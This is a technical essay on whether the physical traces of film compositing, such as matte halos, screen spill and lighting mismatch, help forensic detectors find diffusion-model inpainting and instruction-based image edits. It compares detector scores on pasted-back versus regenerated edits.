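# Do the physical traces of film compositing help detect AI-generated image edits?

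## How composited shots and generated edits are made

Film compositing combines images from separate sources into one picture that looks as though a single camera took it. For example, an artist might place an actor filmed in front of a green screen into a separately photographed street. The join is rarely perfect and can leave a halo, a thin rim of wrong colour or brightness around the actor. Light bouncing off the screen can also tint hair and skin green, which compositors call spill. The lighting may not match either, with the actor lit from the left and the street from the right. Image forensics, the study of where pictures come from and whether anyone has altered them, uses these and other marks to find splices, which are photos containing a region inserted from another source.

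Generative models now make many such alterations. A user paints over part of a photo, or only types a sentence, and gets back a picture in which a person is gone or the words on a sign have changed. Some marks of compositing help to detect some of these edits, depending on how the software made them. A tool that generates a patch and pastes it into an untouched photo still leaves a join that an analyst can look for. If a model redraws the whole frame, there is no join, and the analyst needs other evidence.

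### The compositing equation

Compositing software computes every pixel of the finished picture with one line of arithmetic:

C = αF + (1 − α)B

C is the colour of the pixel in the composite, F is the foreground colour at that point, and B is the colour of the background behind it. Alpha (α) is the share of the pixel that belongs to the foreground, from 0 (none) to 1 (all). The software applies the equation to red, green and blue separately, normally with the same α for all three. A map of α over the whole picture is called a matte.

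Porter and Duff (1984), in *Compositing Digital Images*, proposed storing the matte as a fourth channel, α, beside red, green and blue, because an object's colour doesn't show how much of a pixel the object covers. They also multiplied each colour by its α in advance, which saves a multiplication every time two layers are combined. For example, a pure red object covering half a pixel is stored as (0.5, 0, 0) with an α of 0.5.

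Suppose a red jacket has the colour (200, 40, 40) and the blue-grey wall behind it is (60, 90, 160). Well inside the jacket, α is 1 and the pixel is jacket red. Where the jacket's edge crosses the middle of a pixel, α is 0.5 and the pixel is (130, 65, 100), a dull purple found in neither the jacket nor the wall. Every real photograph has mixed pixels like this along its outlines, and many more in loose hair, smoke, motion blur and out-of-focus areas.

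A rendering program has the positions of its objects, so it can compute α directly. A camera records only C, so the compositor has to infer F and α from it. *Magenta Green Screen*, a 2023 paper on matting, notes that even with a perfectly known background, there are only three equations (one per colour channel) for four unknowns, the three components of F and α. It therefore treats the problem as having no unique answer without an added constraint.

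For example, suppose the screen is pure green, (0, 200, 0), and the camera records (50, 150, 50). The pixel could be solid green cloth of that colour, a grey hair, (100, 100, 100), covering half the pixel, or something bright magenta, (200, 0, 200), covering a quarter of it. All three satisfy the equation exactly, so a person or program needs some idea of what actors look like to prefer the hair.

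### A green-screen shot, step by step

A green-screen shot can contain three physical traces. Keying, the step that separates the actor from the screen, can cause errors along the edge of the matte. Spill, the green light that the screen reflects onto the actor, arises on set. So does mismatched lighting between the layers, which the artist then tries to disguise.

**Filming.** In *Interactive High-Quality Green-Screen Keying via Color Unmixing*, Aksoy, Aydin and colleagues (2016) explain that feature film crews usually record the actors against a controlled background, typically green, and leave everything else to postproduction. Green is suitable because it is very different from skin colours. But the screen is large and bright, so it lights the actor along with the stage lamps. The background is shot elsewhere or made on a computer, and its lighting will differ from the actor's in colour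 and direction unless the crew planned for it.

**Keying.** Software now estimates α for each pixel, along with the colour the foreground would have had without the screen. *A Delaunay Keyer for Colorspace-Local Matte Extraction and Spill Suppression* (Criddle, Holladay and Egbert, 2026) reports that many popular keyers subtract each pixel from an expected screen colour and turn the difference into a matte. The widely used program Primatte instead builds nested polyhedra around the screen colour in colour space and classifies each pixel as background, edge, spill or foreground by the shell its colour falls in. The paper's own keyer lets the artist pick sample colours, usually 20 to 40, and assign each a matte value, then interpolates between them.

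Commercial keyers do not always produce a clean matte. Aksoy and colleagues had a paid compositing artist work with the commercial programs, and on some shots the artist could not reach production quality with any of them. The problems occurred where colours mix, in motion blur, hair and spill. A decade later, Criddle and colleagues still list uneven screens and fine edges among the cases where keyers fail, and artists still combine the output of several keyers to get one usable matte. The trade magazine Computer Graphics World, by contrast, describes modern tools as able to "pull a perfect key" even from grainy or badly compressed footage. Both research teams had a new method to promote, which is a reason to discount their accounts a little, but the manual labour they describe is hard to explain if perfect keys were routine. A matte that is slightly too wide or too narrow, or a foreground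 colour that still contains some of the screen colour, produces a halo.

Some crews change the lighting so that they can measure the matte directly rather than estimate it. In the *Magenta Green Screen* method, the foreground contains no green, so the camera's green channel records the actor as a plain silhouette, which provides the matte. Software must then restore the actor's missing green by colourisation. Where keying is impossible, artists use rotoscoping, tracing the outline by hand.

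**Removing spill.** The artist or the keyer removes the green tint from the subject. Criddle and colleagues treat this as one of the two tasks of keying, so their program returns both a matte and a cleaned picture. Some tint remains if the removal is incomplete, and removing too much distorts the subject's real colours.

**Matching colour.** A foreground placed over a new background usually looks stuck on, because the two layers were not shot together. A green-screen template that ProVideo Coalition published for the compositing program Nuke splits the foreground into a core and an edge, so that the artist can treat the soft outline separately from the solid interior. It also adds a "light wrap", which spreads a little of the background's brightness over the subject's outline. A ProVideo Coalition tutorial on the program After Effects adds edge lighting, blur between layers and basic colour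 correction. These techniques can bring the overall tint and contrast of the layers close together, but colour correction cannot easily move a highlight from one cheek to the other, so a mismatch in the direction of light tends to remain after the colours have been matched.

**Adding shadows.** The actor's shadow falls on green fabric on set, so keying out the fabric may remove the shadow too. The compositor either recovers the shadow from the darker parts of the screen or makes a new one, then lays it over the background as a separate layer. A recovered shadow may have the wrong shape because the new scene usually has a different floor and different lighting.

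### Edits with a latent diffusion model

A diffusion model makes a picture by removing noise. During training, it learns to estimate a cleaner image from a noisy one. To generate a picture, it starts from noise and repeats that step, with a text prompt guiding what the picture shows. Doing this on millions of pixels takes a lot of computation, so a latent diffusion model works on a compressed version. It uses an autoencoder, whose encoder turns the photo into a much smaller grid of numbers, called the latent code, and whose decoder turns such a grid back into pixels.

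The best-known way to edit a photo with such a model is inpainting. The user supplies the photo, a mask that marks the region to replace, and usually a prompt. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, write the whole operation as

x̃ = D(ReverseDiffusion(E(x), M))

where x is the original photo, M the mask (1 inside the region to fill, 0 elsewhere), E the encoder, D the decoder and x̃ the result.

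The encoder first compresses the photo, whether or not part of it is masked. Stable Diffusion, the open model family on which much of this research relies, shrinks each side by a factor of eight, so a photo of 512 by 512 pixels becomes a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each representing a block of 8 by 8 pixels. The model then fills the masked cells with new content by removing noise step by step, using the rest of the picture as context. Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2026) used between 10 and 50 steps for most models in *TGIF2*, a large collection of inpainted photos for forensic research. Finally, the decoder turns the grid back into pixels.

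That last step matters most for forensics, because the decoder produces every pixel in the frame. Even if the model left every cell outside the mask unchanged, the pixels there would be new, decoded from a code too small to hold all the fine detail of the original. Mareen and colleagues show a portrait into which a model had painted a pair of skis. In an enlarged view, the teeth, sunglasses and beard all differ slightly from the original photo, although the requested edit didn't involve the face. One model, Stable Diffusion XL, also shifts the colour of the whole picture.

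The software can then deliver the decoder's output as it is, which gives a regenerated edit. Because the model has output the whole picture, every pixel may have changed, even though only one region looks different. Alternatively, the software can cut the new region out of that output and insert it into the original photo. This gives a pasted-back edit, in which all the other pixels stay the same.

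The 1984 compositing equation describes pasting back exactly, with the decoder's output as F, the original photo as B and the mask as α. Unlike in a film shot, the software does not have to recover the matte from a photograph, because the user or the program supplied it at the start.

According to Hugging Face's *Inpainting* guide for Diffusers, a widely used open library, models trained specially for inpainting learn to create natural transitions between old and new content, which makes them more likely to alter the area outside the mask. A function in the library restores that area to the original but makes the transitions less natural. The user can also blur the mask, which gives it fractional values near the border and blends the old and new content there, much as a soft matte does. Another option crops a window around the masked region, enlarges it, inpaints it at the higher resolution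 and lays the result over the original.

Commercial tools don't let the user choose whether an edit is pasted back into the original photo. Adobe's Firefly model, as Mareen and colleagues used it through Photoshop in early 2024, returned only pasted-back edits and automatically added a gradient along the border. Nebioglu and colleagues list Photoshop's Generative Fill, the crop option in Diffusers and the "Only masked" setting of the interface Automatic1111 among the common tools that restore the original background or come close to it. So two people can run the same kind of model with the same prompt on the same photo and get pictures that differ in whether the original background is kept, which is the difference that matters most here.

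### Editors that take a sentence

An instruction-based editor needs no mask. The user uploads a photo and types "remove the sign" or "make the man older", and the model determines from the instruction which part of the scene to change. *LocateEdit-Bench* (2026), a test set for finding such edits, contrasts this with inpainting, in which an explicit mask gives the edit a clear boundary, and names BAGEL and Google's Gemini 2.5 as models that edit from language alone. *Seeing the Edit* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a real photo with one thing changed, even though the editor has regenerated the entire image.

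An editor that redraws the whole image changes pixels even in regions nobody asked it to edit, so researchers cannot find the edited region just by subtracting the original from the result. Subtraction would work for a pasted-back edit, where the difference is zero everywhere outside the patch, at least until someone compresses the file again. *PromptForge-350k* (2026), another collection of edited images, reports that Kontext and Google's Nano-Banana also crop the input slightly, so the old and new pictures do not line up. It first aligns each pair, then uses a separate vision model to compare what the pictures depict at each position, because the raw pixels vary in unedited regions. Nguyen and colleagues also align their pairs, and mark a region as edited only where the difference in colour, structure and perceived appearance passes a threshold. Both methods need the original photo, which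 an investigator seldom has.

Some of these editors accept a mask, but the mask may not protect the rest of the image. OpenAI's older DALL·E 2 confined its edits to the masked region. A reply in the forum thread *Mask is completely ignored in the image edit api* quotes the company's documentation for its successor, gpt-image-1, which describes masking as "entirely prompt-based" because the model uses the mask as guidance and may not follow its shape precisely. The reply adds that the model regenerates the whole image and redraws the unmasked part as closely as it can. In a statement copied into the thread *Image editing / inpainting with a mask for gpt-image-1 replaces the entire image*, OpenAI's support staff confirmed that this was a known limitation and said they planned to add precise inpainting. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide offers the company's current models, GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst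 and Flare, for changing an existing picture "either partially or entirely", and recommends Sunburst where precision matters most. "Partially" here refers to what the picture shows and doesn't guarantee that the remaining pixels are preserved. The guide also describes editing over several turns of a conversation. If the model redraws the frame each time, a photo edited this way may have been regenerated several times.

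### Three cases

Most of the evidence on compositing traces sorts itself by three ways of making a picture.

| Case | Do two sources meet at a boundary? | Was a coloured screen present? | Did one real light illuminate everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite of photographed layers | Yes, along the matte | Yes in a green-screen shot; no if the artist cut the subject out of an ordinary photo | Usually not; each layer had its own light |
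| Pasted-back edit | Yes, along the mask | No | No; real light fell on the photo, none on the patch |
| Regenerated edit | No; one model output every pixel | No | No; the source photo had real light, but the model redrew it and invented the light on any new content |

A composite and a pasted-back edit are both splices, but the inserted region comes from a different source. The name of the product used is not enough to tell whether an edit is regenerated or pasted-back, because anyone can cut the changed part out of an instruction-based editor's output and lay it over the original photo, which turns a regenerated edit into a pasted-back one.

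A generated object can have highlights and a shadow that look entirely right, because the model has learned from many photographs how lit objects appear. But no lamp or sun produced them, and nothing in the process computes where the light in the scene must have been. Checking whether they agree with the rest of the picture requires measurement.

### Detectors and their scores

Forensic software comes in two main types. A forgery localiser marks the manipulated pixels in an image by looking for inconsistencies, such as mismatched compression traces, mismatched sensor noise, or an unnatural transition along a border. A synthetic-image detector uses the subtle traces that generators leave to give the whole image one score for being AI-generated. *EDGER* (2026), a paper on localisation, divides the field in the same way. It notes that when a regenerated edit leaves the generator's noise throughout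 the frame, it is not obvious whether a localiser should mark only the region whose content changed or the entire image.

The usual score for a localiser is F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of marked pixels that really were manipulated) with recall (the share of manipulated pixels that the localiser marked):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a localiser marks 1,000 pixels, 800 of them correctly, in a picture with 1,600 manipulated pixels, its precision is 0.8, its recall 0.5 and its F1 about 0.62. Marking the whole picture gives a low F1 when the edit is small, about 0.08 for an edit that covers 4% of the frame.

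Most studies of synthetic-image detectors report the AUC, the chance that the detector scores a random fake above a random real image. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect detector reaches 100%. Mareen and colleagues preferred AUC to F1 because some of these detectors label too many images fake, which inflates F1. The AUC doesn't depend on a cut-off between real and fake, so it is fair for comparing methods. However, a detector with a high AUC can still miss most fakes or flag many real photos as fake at the cut-off its makers chose.

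## Matte edges in composited images

Over most of a green-screen frame, the keyer only has to separate actor pixels from screen pixels. The outline is harder because the camera has already mixed the two colours there. This strip of mixed pixels is usually a few pixels wide even when the outline is still and sharp. Hair widens it, because a single hair is often thinner than a pixel. Motion blur does too. If a hand travels 12 pixels while the shutter is open, its edge becomes a ramp about 12 pixels wide, in which each pixel receives light from the hand for part of the exposure and from the screen for the rest. An out-of-focus lens also widens the strip, because it spreads the light from every point over a small disc, so light from the actor and the screen lands on the same pixels.

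A small colour error in one pixel along the actor's outline would go unnoticed, but the same error in every pixel of the outline produces a visible halo.

### How a halo forms

Suppose the actor's skin is (200, 150, 120) and the screen is (40, 180, 60). Where the skin covers half a pixel, the camera records the average of the two, (120, 165, 90). When the compositor places the actor over a dark background of (20, 20, 30), that pixel should be the average of the skin and the new background, (110, 85, 75), a muted brown.

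To get the correct colour, the software must first recover the skin colour from the mixture. If it skips that step and blends the recorded value at α = 0.5, the result is (70, 92.5, 60), which is a quarter skin, a quarter green screen and half new background. This pixel is nearly as bright as the correct one, but its strongest channel is green instead of red, so the actor has a thin olive outline. The outline appears even though the matte is correct, because the foreground colour is wrong. Television engineers had the same problem when they keyed weather presenters over maps. The patent *Chroma keyer with fringe control offset* lists the mixing-in of the screen's hue among the unwanted artefacts of keying circuits.

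Other mistakes at the same pixel give different rims. In the last three rows of this table, the software recovered the skin colour correctly.

| Mistake | Result | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| None | (110, 85, 75) | Muted brown |
| Screen colour left in the foreground | (70, 92.5, 60) | Olive green |
| Matte too wide, α = 0.8 | (164, 124, 102) | Light tan, too bright for an edge |
| Matte too narrow, α = 0.2 | (56, 46, 48) | Dark, close to the background |
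| Alpha applied twice | (60, 47.5, 45) | Dark brown |

A matte that is too wide often includes some pure green screen beyond the actor, which adds a solid green line outside the mixed pixels. A matte that is too narrow is less noticeable over a dark background, but it removes fine hair and makes the head look cut out with scissors.

Applying alpha twice by mistake can leave a dark outline around the subject. In a file that stores colours already multiplied by α, as Porter and Duff proposed, this pixel's skin is (100, 75, 60). If the next program multiplies by α again, the skin contributes a quarter of its colour instead of half. With a subject and background of equal brightness, the pixel would come out a quarter darker than either.

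A related error occurs in colour correction. In *Getting into compositing?*, a tutorial for beginners, Bull blames many ugly edges on artists who correct the multiplied colours directly. If the artist adds 20 to each channel of the stored pixel, it becomes (120, 95, 80), which corresponds to a skin colour of (240, 190, 160). The skin colour at the edge has brightened by 40, while the solid skin beside it has brightened by only 20. Bull recommends dividing by α, correcting the colour and then multiplying by α again.

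Even when an edge has the right colour, its texture can be wrong. An actor with a crisp outline looks pasted on if everything else at that distance is slightly soft. Grain causes a similar problem, because noise in the green screen carries over into the new background wherever the matte lets some of the screen through. The patent *Screen filtering boundary detection for noise filtering prior to image compositing* proposes smoothing the screen before keying but leaving narrow transitions unfiltered, since filtering them would soften the subject's edges and fine detail. This leaves a thin band of grain around the subject.

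Sharpening and JPEG compression can leave similar marks, so a rim does not prove that a picture was composited. Sharpening software compares each pixel with a blurred copy of the image and exaggerates the difference. At a border between a dark area of brightness 50 and a light one of 200, it might push the nearest pixels to 25 and 225, which creates a dark rim beside a bright one. Strong JPEG compression leaves ripples beside hard edges, and it can smear colour across an outline because it usually stores colour at a lower resolution than brightness. Both processes affect every strong edge in the picture, while a bad matte affects only the inserted object, so an analyst can often rule them out by checking the other edges.

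High-dynamic-range (HDR) photos are harder to rule out. The phone merges several exposures taken a moment apart, and a person who moved between them can have a pale double edge that nothing else in the scene has. In *computational photography is the biggest upcoming authentication challenge* (2016), the forensic software company Amped Software described how panorama modes equalise, merge and crop several pictures, and asked whether the result still counts as an original.

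### Measuring blur and colour at an edge

The simplest forensic test of an edge measures the width of its transition. The analyst draws a short line across the outline and counts the pixels over which the brightness changes. Objects at the same distance from the camera, moving at the same speed, should have transitions of similar width. An inserted object may not match, because it has the blur of its own lens and exposure, or blur that an artist added to hide the join.

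Added blur can itself be detectable. *Focus Manipulation Detection via Photometric Histogram Analysis* presents a test that detects artificial blurring by how it disturbs the normal relationships between a pixel's intensity and other cues. The test was 98% accurate on the hardest cases in a new dataset, in which the blur matched the distances in the scene. But the paper also lists the iPhone 7 Plus's portrait mode as a source of such blur. A positive result therefore shows only that software blurred part of the picture, and millions of phones have a camera mode that does this.

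Portrait mode is the most awkward false alarm because it is a kind of compositing. In *Apple's Synthetic Defocus Noise Pattern*, Vázquez-Padín, Pérez-González and Pérez-Miguélez (2025) worked out the steps on recent iPhones. The phone takes an ordinary photo, estimates the distance to each part of the scene and uses a neural network to make a matte of any people. It then keeps the sharp photo where the matte marks the subject and uses a blurred copy elsewhere. Their formula for this is the compositing equation with a matte of zeros and ones, except that both layers come from the same photo. Mistakes in the matte occur in the usual places. The photography site PictureCorrect, in *How Your Phone Camera Fakes Background Blur*, lists hair, fur, glasses and motion blur, and describes the resulting "cutout" look.

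Some researchers have applied blur measurements to green-screen video. A keyed actor and the new background come from different recordings, so there is little reason to expect their blur to vary together. *Chroma key background detection for digital video* (Bagiwa, Wahab and colleagues, 2016) describes a detector that extracts a blurring artefact and analyses its statistical correlation to decide whether the video uses a chroma key. The detector found 91.12% of the manipulated material and wrongly flagged 1.95% of the rest.

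At those rates, false alarms can outnumber correct detections if composites are rare. Among 10,000 clips of which 100 are composites, the detector would flag about 91 composites and 193 ordinary clips. Even a correct detection doesn't establish deception, since weather forecasts use chroma keys every day.

The accuracy is also uncertain. Bagiwa's 2017 doctoral thesis, *Passive video forgery detection using frame correlation statistical features*, reports 99.12% accuracy for chroma-key detection with blurring features. That figure can't come from the rates in the 2016 paper, which are 91.12% of fakes caught and 98.05% of real material passed. Accuracy is an average of those two rates, weighted by the amounts of fake and real material, so it can't exceed 98.05%. The thesis must describe a different test or a revised method.

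*Blue Screen Video Forgery Detection and Localization* (2021), a later paper by Shafii, Bagiwa and colleagues, is more critical of the 2016 technique, saying it could not achieve accuracy and reliability at the same time. It also says that a 2011 method, which checks the correlation of colour signals along edges, is easily disrupted by noise and other moving objects, and that a 2017 method misses small inserted regions. The paper's own detector compares the variety of grey levels in a foreground block with that in the neighbouring background. It caught 98.02% of forgeries with 1.99% false positives, but the paper lists only ten short clips, totalling 2,260 frames. That is too little evidence to judge how any of these methods would perform on a professional key.

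Colour offers another measurement, based on how surfaces reflect light. Under roughly white light, a surface returns a mixture of its own colour and, where it shines, the colour of the lamp. Shen, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of splicing edges in tampered image based on Dichromatic Reflection Model*, use this to sort edges by how they affect two quantities. One is a measure of saturation,

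S = 1 − min(R, G, B) / (R + G + B)

and the other is a pair of colour differences,

o₁ = (R − G)/2 and o₂ = B/2 − (R + G)/4

A highlight adds about the same amount to all three channels, so it changes S but not o₁ or o₂. A border between two materials changes all three quantities. Shen and colleagues argue that the directions of surfaces and light change abruptly at a splice, which changes o₁ and o₂ but not S. They mark every edge with that pattern as a splice.

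Ordinary shading has the same signature. If half of the skin from the earlier example is in shade, (200, 150, 120) becomes (100, 75, 60) there. S is 0.74 on both sides, while o₁ falls from 25 to 12.5. The rule would mark the edge of that shadow as a splice, and the paper's own summary of edge types gives shadows, shading and splices identical entries. The rule also misses splices that join two different materials, as real ones often do, because S changes. Its mean F1 was 0.49 on a standard set of spliced photos from Columbia University, against 0.42 for an earlier colour-edge method. Those splices were fairly crude, made automatically with little regard for the scene. The test needs no training data and may help an analyst who can look at each marked edge and discard the shadows, but it is weak evidence by itself.

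### Networks trained on boundaries

Researchers can train a neural network on many spliced photos to recognize splice edges, instead of writing a rule for what those edges look like. But the network may learn what forgers tend to insert, such as people, rather than how a join looks. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Image Manipulation Detection by Multi-View Multi-Scale Supervision*, designed MVSS-Net to avoid this. One of its two branches takes the ordinary picture, passes its intermediate results through Sobel filters, which respond to sudden changes, and outlines the tampered region. The other takes a version of the picture with the scene content suppressed, leaving mostly noise. A final stage combines the two into a map of suspect pixels.

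Training penalizes the network for errors in the outline of the altered area (80% of the weight), wrongly marked pixels (16%) and misclassifying the whole image as altered or genuine (4%). The last term is included for unaltered photos. Wrongly marking a few pixels of a genuine photo barely raises a penalty averaged over all pixels, so that penalty does little to prevent such errors. Chen and colleagues complain that earlier researchers had mostly tested on manipulated images alone and so never noticed how often their detectors flagged genuine ones.

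Two years before, a detector for face swaps had gone further and searched for nothing but the boundary. The face-swapping programs of the time generated a new face and then blended it into the original frame, so *Face X-ray for More General Face Forgery Detection* (2019) trained a network to draw the blend. From a matte M, it defines a map

B = 4M(1 − M)

which is 0 wherever the matte is 0 or 1 and reaches 1 where the matte is 0.5. In a real photo the whole map should be black. In a face swap it shows a glowing ring around the face.

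The training pictures contained no generated faces. For each real face, the program chose another real face with a similar arrangement of features, matched their average colours, and blended them through a randomly distorted, blurred mask. Training a network to detect the join generalised much better than training it to detect the quirks of one program. A network trained only on these blended pictures reached an AUC of 98.52% on four kinds of face manipulation absent from its training data. A conventional classifier trained on one of the four reached 99.38% on that kind but 49.13%, no better than guessing, on another.

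It also failed when the join was weak or missing. Its AUC fell from 87.35% on lightly compressed video to 61.6% on heavily compressed video. According to the paper, the method may not work on an entirely synthetic image, but fake news would usually need blending because software was unlikely to be able to generate a whole realistic picture with the desired background. That assumption was reasonable in 2019, but editing tools that redraw the entire frame have since invalidated it.

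### Boundaries that nobody can see

A skilled compositor can paint out every visible halo and still leave a statistical boundary in the image data, because the two sides of the join came from different sensors and probably different software. If the artist enlarged or rotated the insert, the software calculated its new pixels from neighbouring old ones, which leaves regular correlations that the background doesn't have. A sharpened photo, on the other hand, can have an obvious halo even though it all came from one source. The halo and the statistical boundary are therefore separate pieces of evidence, even when they appear in the same place.

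Sensor noise is the best-studied example. Some pixels on a sensor are slightly more sensitive than others, and each camera has its own pattern of these differences. An analyst can estimate the pattern by averaging the noise from many photos taken with that camera, then check whether a suspect photo contains it, since a region from elsewhere will lack it. Vázquez-Padín and colleagues cite a test on over a million photos from 6,896 cameras, in which 97.6% of true matches were found at the usual threshold, with one false alarm in 100,000.

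This only works if the analyst has the camera or a good number of its photos. Cozzolino and Verdoliva (2018), in *Noiseprint*, avoided this requirement by looking for traces of the camera model rather than the individual sensor. They trained a network on patches 48 pixels square to produce similar noise patterns for two patches from the same camera model and the same position in the frame, and different patterns otherwise. What the patches depict doesn't help with this task, so the network learns to discard the scene and keep the traces of the camera's processing.

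Position matters because much of that processing repeats on a fixed grid, such as the 8 by 8 blocks of JPEG compression. If a forger pastes a copied region a few pixels off the grid, or rotates it, the pattern breaks, even if both parts came from the same photo. Once trained, the network needs only the suspect picture, and an analyst can sometimes see the inserted region directly in its output.

Resizing and recompression weaken these traces. TruFor (Guillaro, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) therefore also learns to tell patches apart by their editing history. Its training set had 24,757 photos from 1,475 camera models, edited with 512 combinations of resizing, compression and brightness or contrast changes. TruFor feeds the resulting noise pattern and the image itself into one network, which outputs a map of anomalies. A second map estimates where the first is reliable, because genuine photos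 also have odd-looking regions, and very uniform areas often cause false positives. The final score gives less weight to anomalies where the second map indicates low reliability.

Portrait mode creates a noise boundary as well as a visible one. Blurring the background removes its natural grain, so the iPhone adds synthetic noise to match the rest of the photo. The sharp subject keeps the sensor's noise pattern, while the background has one that is fixed for a given phone model and software version. In photos from three iPhone 11 Pro owners, Vázquez-Padín and colleagues found that every portrait-mode picture scored well above the threshold for a camera match, even when compared with another owner's phone. Raising the threshold didn't solve the problem, but excluding the blurred regions greatly reduced the false matches. *Boon or Bane* (Klier and Baier, 2026) describes similar errors among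 other phones of the same model or brand, especially with artificial background blur. These studies tested camera matching, not splice detection, but such photos contain a real change in noise that a splice localiser could detect.

*Learning JPEG Compression Artifacts for Image Manipulation Detection and Localization* (Kwon, Nam and colleagues, 2021) presents CAT-Net, a detector that focuses on compression history. JPEG turns each block of 8 by 8 pixels into 64 numbers that describe patterns from coarse to fine, then divides each number by a step size and rounds the result. The untouched part of a spliced photo has usually been compressed this way twice, once in the camera and once when the forger saved the edited image.

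Compressing an image twice rounds its values twice, which leaves gaps in their histogram. In the paper's example, the first step size is 7 and the second is 2. After the first compression, the only possible values are multiples of 7, such as 0, 7, 14, 21 and 28. Halving and rounding these gives 0, 4, 7, 11 and 14, so a histogram of the untouched area has nothing at 1, 2, 5 or 6. The inserted region had its own grid of blocks in its old photo, and that grid lines up with the new one in only one of 64 possible positions. In the other 63, the region looks as if it had been compressed once, and its histogram doesn't have these gaps.

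CAT-Net takes as input both an image's pixels and the DCT coefficients stored in its JPEG file. Kwon and colleagues first trained part of the network to distinguish single from double compression, then trained the whole network to mark manipulated regions. The method depends on the background photo having been a JPEG before the edit, because a forger who starts from an uncompressed file doesn't create a contrast between single and double compression.

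Guillaro and colleagues compared these detectors on seven collections, mostly of conventional splices and copied regions. The last column gives each detector's accuracy at its best cut-off.

| Detector | Real photos passed | Manipulated photos caught | Accuracy at default cut-off | Accuracy at best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVSS-Net | 28.5% | 88.6% | 58.6% | 67.5% |
| CAT-Net, version 2 | 41.6% | 88.2% | 64.9% | 72.9% |
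| TruFor | 90.9% | 65.6% | 78.3% | 79.0% |

At their default settings, MVSS-Net and CAT-Net flagged most of the real photos as manipulated, although Chen and colleagues had tried to prevent this. TruFor flagged far fewer real photos but missed about a third of the manipulated ones. Part of its lead comes from a better default cut-off, since the gap narrows when every detector uses its ideal cut-off. An investigator with one suspicious photo and no set of known examples can't choose that ideal cut-off, so the default figures are closer to the results they would get.

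Sharing a picture online lowers detectors' scores more than a badly chosen cut-off does, because social networks resize and recompress uploads. On a set of 100 spliced photos, TruFor's F1 for marking the inserted region fell from 0.93 to 0.69 after Facebook processed the files and to 0.47 after WhatsApp did. CAT-Net's fell from 0.58 to 0.31 and 0.25, respectively. A visible green rim would probably survive the same processing, since it only has to remain wide enough to see.

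## Whether a generated edit has an edge to find

A pasted-back edit always contains a boundary, because the pixels inside the mask came from a decoder and those outside it came from a camera. But the boundary may be invisible, since the model had the rest of the photo as context when it generated the patch. If a user adds a lamp in front of a wall, the model also generates the strip of wall around the lamp, in nearly the same colour as the real wall next to it.

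### Why pasting back rarely leaves a halo

The compositing equation shows how much this helps. If the matte is wrong by Δα at some pixel, the colour there is wrong by

ΔC = Δα(F − B)

In the earlier green-screen example, the skin had a red value of 200 and the new background had 20, so a matte that was 0.3 too high made the pixel 54 levels too red. If the mask line instead crosses a wall with a red value of 180 in the photo and 182 in the decoder's version, the same error changes the pixel by 0.6, less than one of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. There is also no green screen, so no screen colour can remain at the edge.

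Photoshop adds a gradient around a Firefly patch, which softens the join further. Mareen, Karageorgiou and colleagues (2024) report in *TGIF*, the smaller collection that preceded TGIF2, that this gradient makes the mask a few pixels larger than the user's. They used the same softened mask to paste in their Stable Diffusion 2 patches.

A visible edge can still appear where F and B differ a lot. The mask might cut through a striped sleeve, leaving new stripes that don't meet the old ones, or the model might change the colours of the whole frame, as Stable Diffusion XL does.

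### The same patch in two different surroundings

The TGIF2 collection allows a direct comparison of pasted-back and regenerated edits. Mareen and colleagues started with 3,124 photos from COCO, a public set of everyday scenes with labelled objects, and made 271,788 edited pictures with six generators: Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion XL, Adobe Firefly and three versions of FLUX.1, a newer open model. They saved both pasted-back and regenerated versions for four generators, but only pasted-back edits for Firefly and only regenerated ones for Stable Diffusion XL.

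They used three kinds of mask: the outline of an object, a box around an object, and a rectangle of random size and position. With the first two, the prompt named the object already there, so a real cat was replaced with a generated cat. With the random rectangles, the prompt was empty. The random masks are useful because a localiser can't find them by guessing which object someone would want to change.

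Mareen and colleagues then ran eight existing localisers, without retraining, on the test pictures. These are the average F1 scores for the three best and for MVSS-Net++, a later version of the edge-supervised MVSS-Net. MMFusion combines several forensic signals in one network.

| Localiser | Pasted-back, object masks | Pasted-back, random masks | Pasted-back, all | Regenerated, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
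| CAT-Net | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| TruFor | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.14 |
| MMFusion | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| MVSS-Net++ | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

None of the other four localisers averaged more than 0.18 on the pasted-back edits.

The researchers made each pasted-back edit by cutting the generated patch out of the regenerated image and pasting it into the original photo, so the two versions contain the same generated pixels and differ only in their surroundings. On object-masked edits by the fastest version of FLUX.1, CAT-Net scored 0.88 with the original surroundings and 0.05 with the regenerated ones. It was therefore relying on the contrast between a patch with no compression history and a photo that still had one, rather than recognising generated content.

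The results on random masks support this. CAT-Net scored slightly higher on them than on object masks, as expected if it ignores what the picture shows. TruFor and MMFusion scored lower on random masks, mostly with FLUX.1 edits. With FLUX.1 [dev], TruFor fell from 0.73 on object masks to 0.58 on random ones, and MMFusion fell from 0.59 to 0.45. Mareen and colleagues suspect that both partly depend on the outlines of objects or on what the picture shows.

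I think CAT-Net's success in analysing compression is good evidence that pasting back a generated edit leaves a statistical seam. But I don't think we can conclude that there is no visible halo just because MVSS-Net++, which learned from edges, fails; that failure is poor evidence.

### Testing the statistical explanation

Resaving an edit as an ordinary JPEG is a good test, because a halo wide enough to see should survive it, while a difference in compression history may not. In the 2024 TGIF experiments, Mareen and colleagues resaved the pasted-back edits at JPEG quality 80, a common setting. CAT-Net's F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.05 on the Stable Diffusion 2 edits and from 0.85 to 0.07 on the Firefly edits. The F1 of TruFor, which uses noise patterns as well as the picture itself, fell from 0.83 to 0.32 on the Stable Diffusion 2 edits and from 0.79 to 0.44 on the Firefly edits.

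The rounding in JPEG compression can explain the collapse. In the earlier CAT-Net example, compressing with a step size of 7 and then 2 left gaps in the histogram. In the reverse order, the first compression leaves multiples of 2, such as 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14. Dividing these by 7 and rounding gives 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2 and 2, which has no gaps. So if the source photos had a quality above 80, the new save would have removed most of the evidence that CAT-Net needs.

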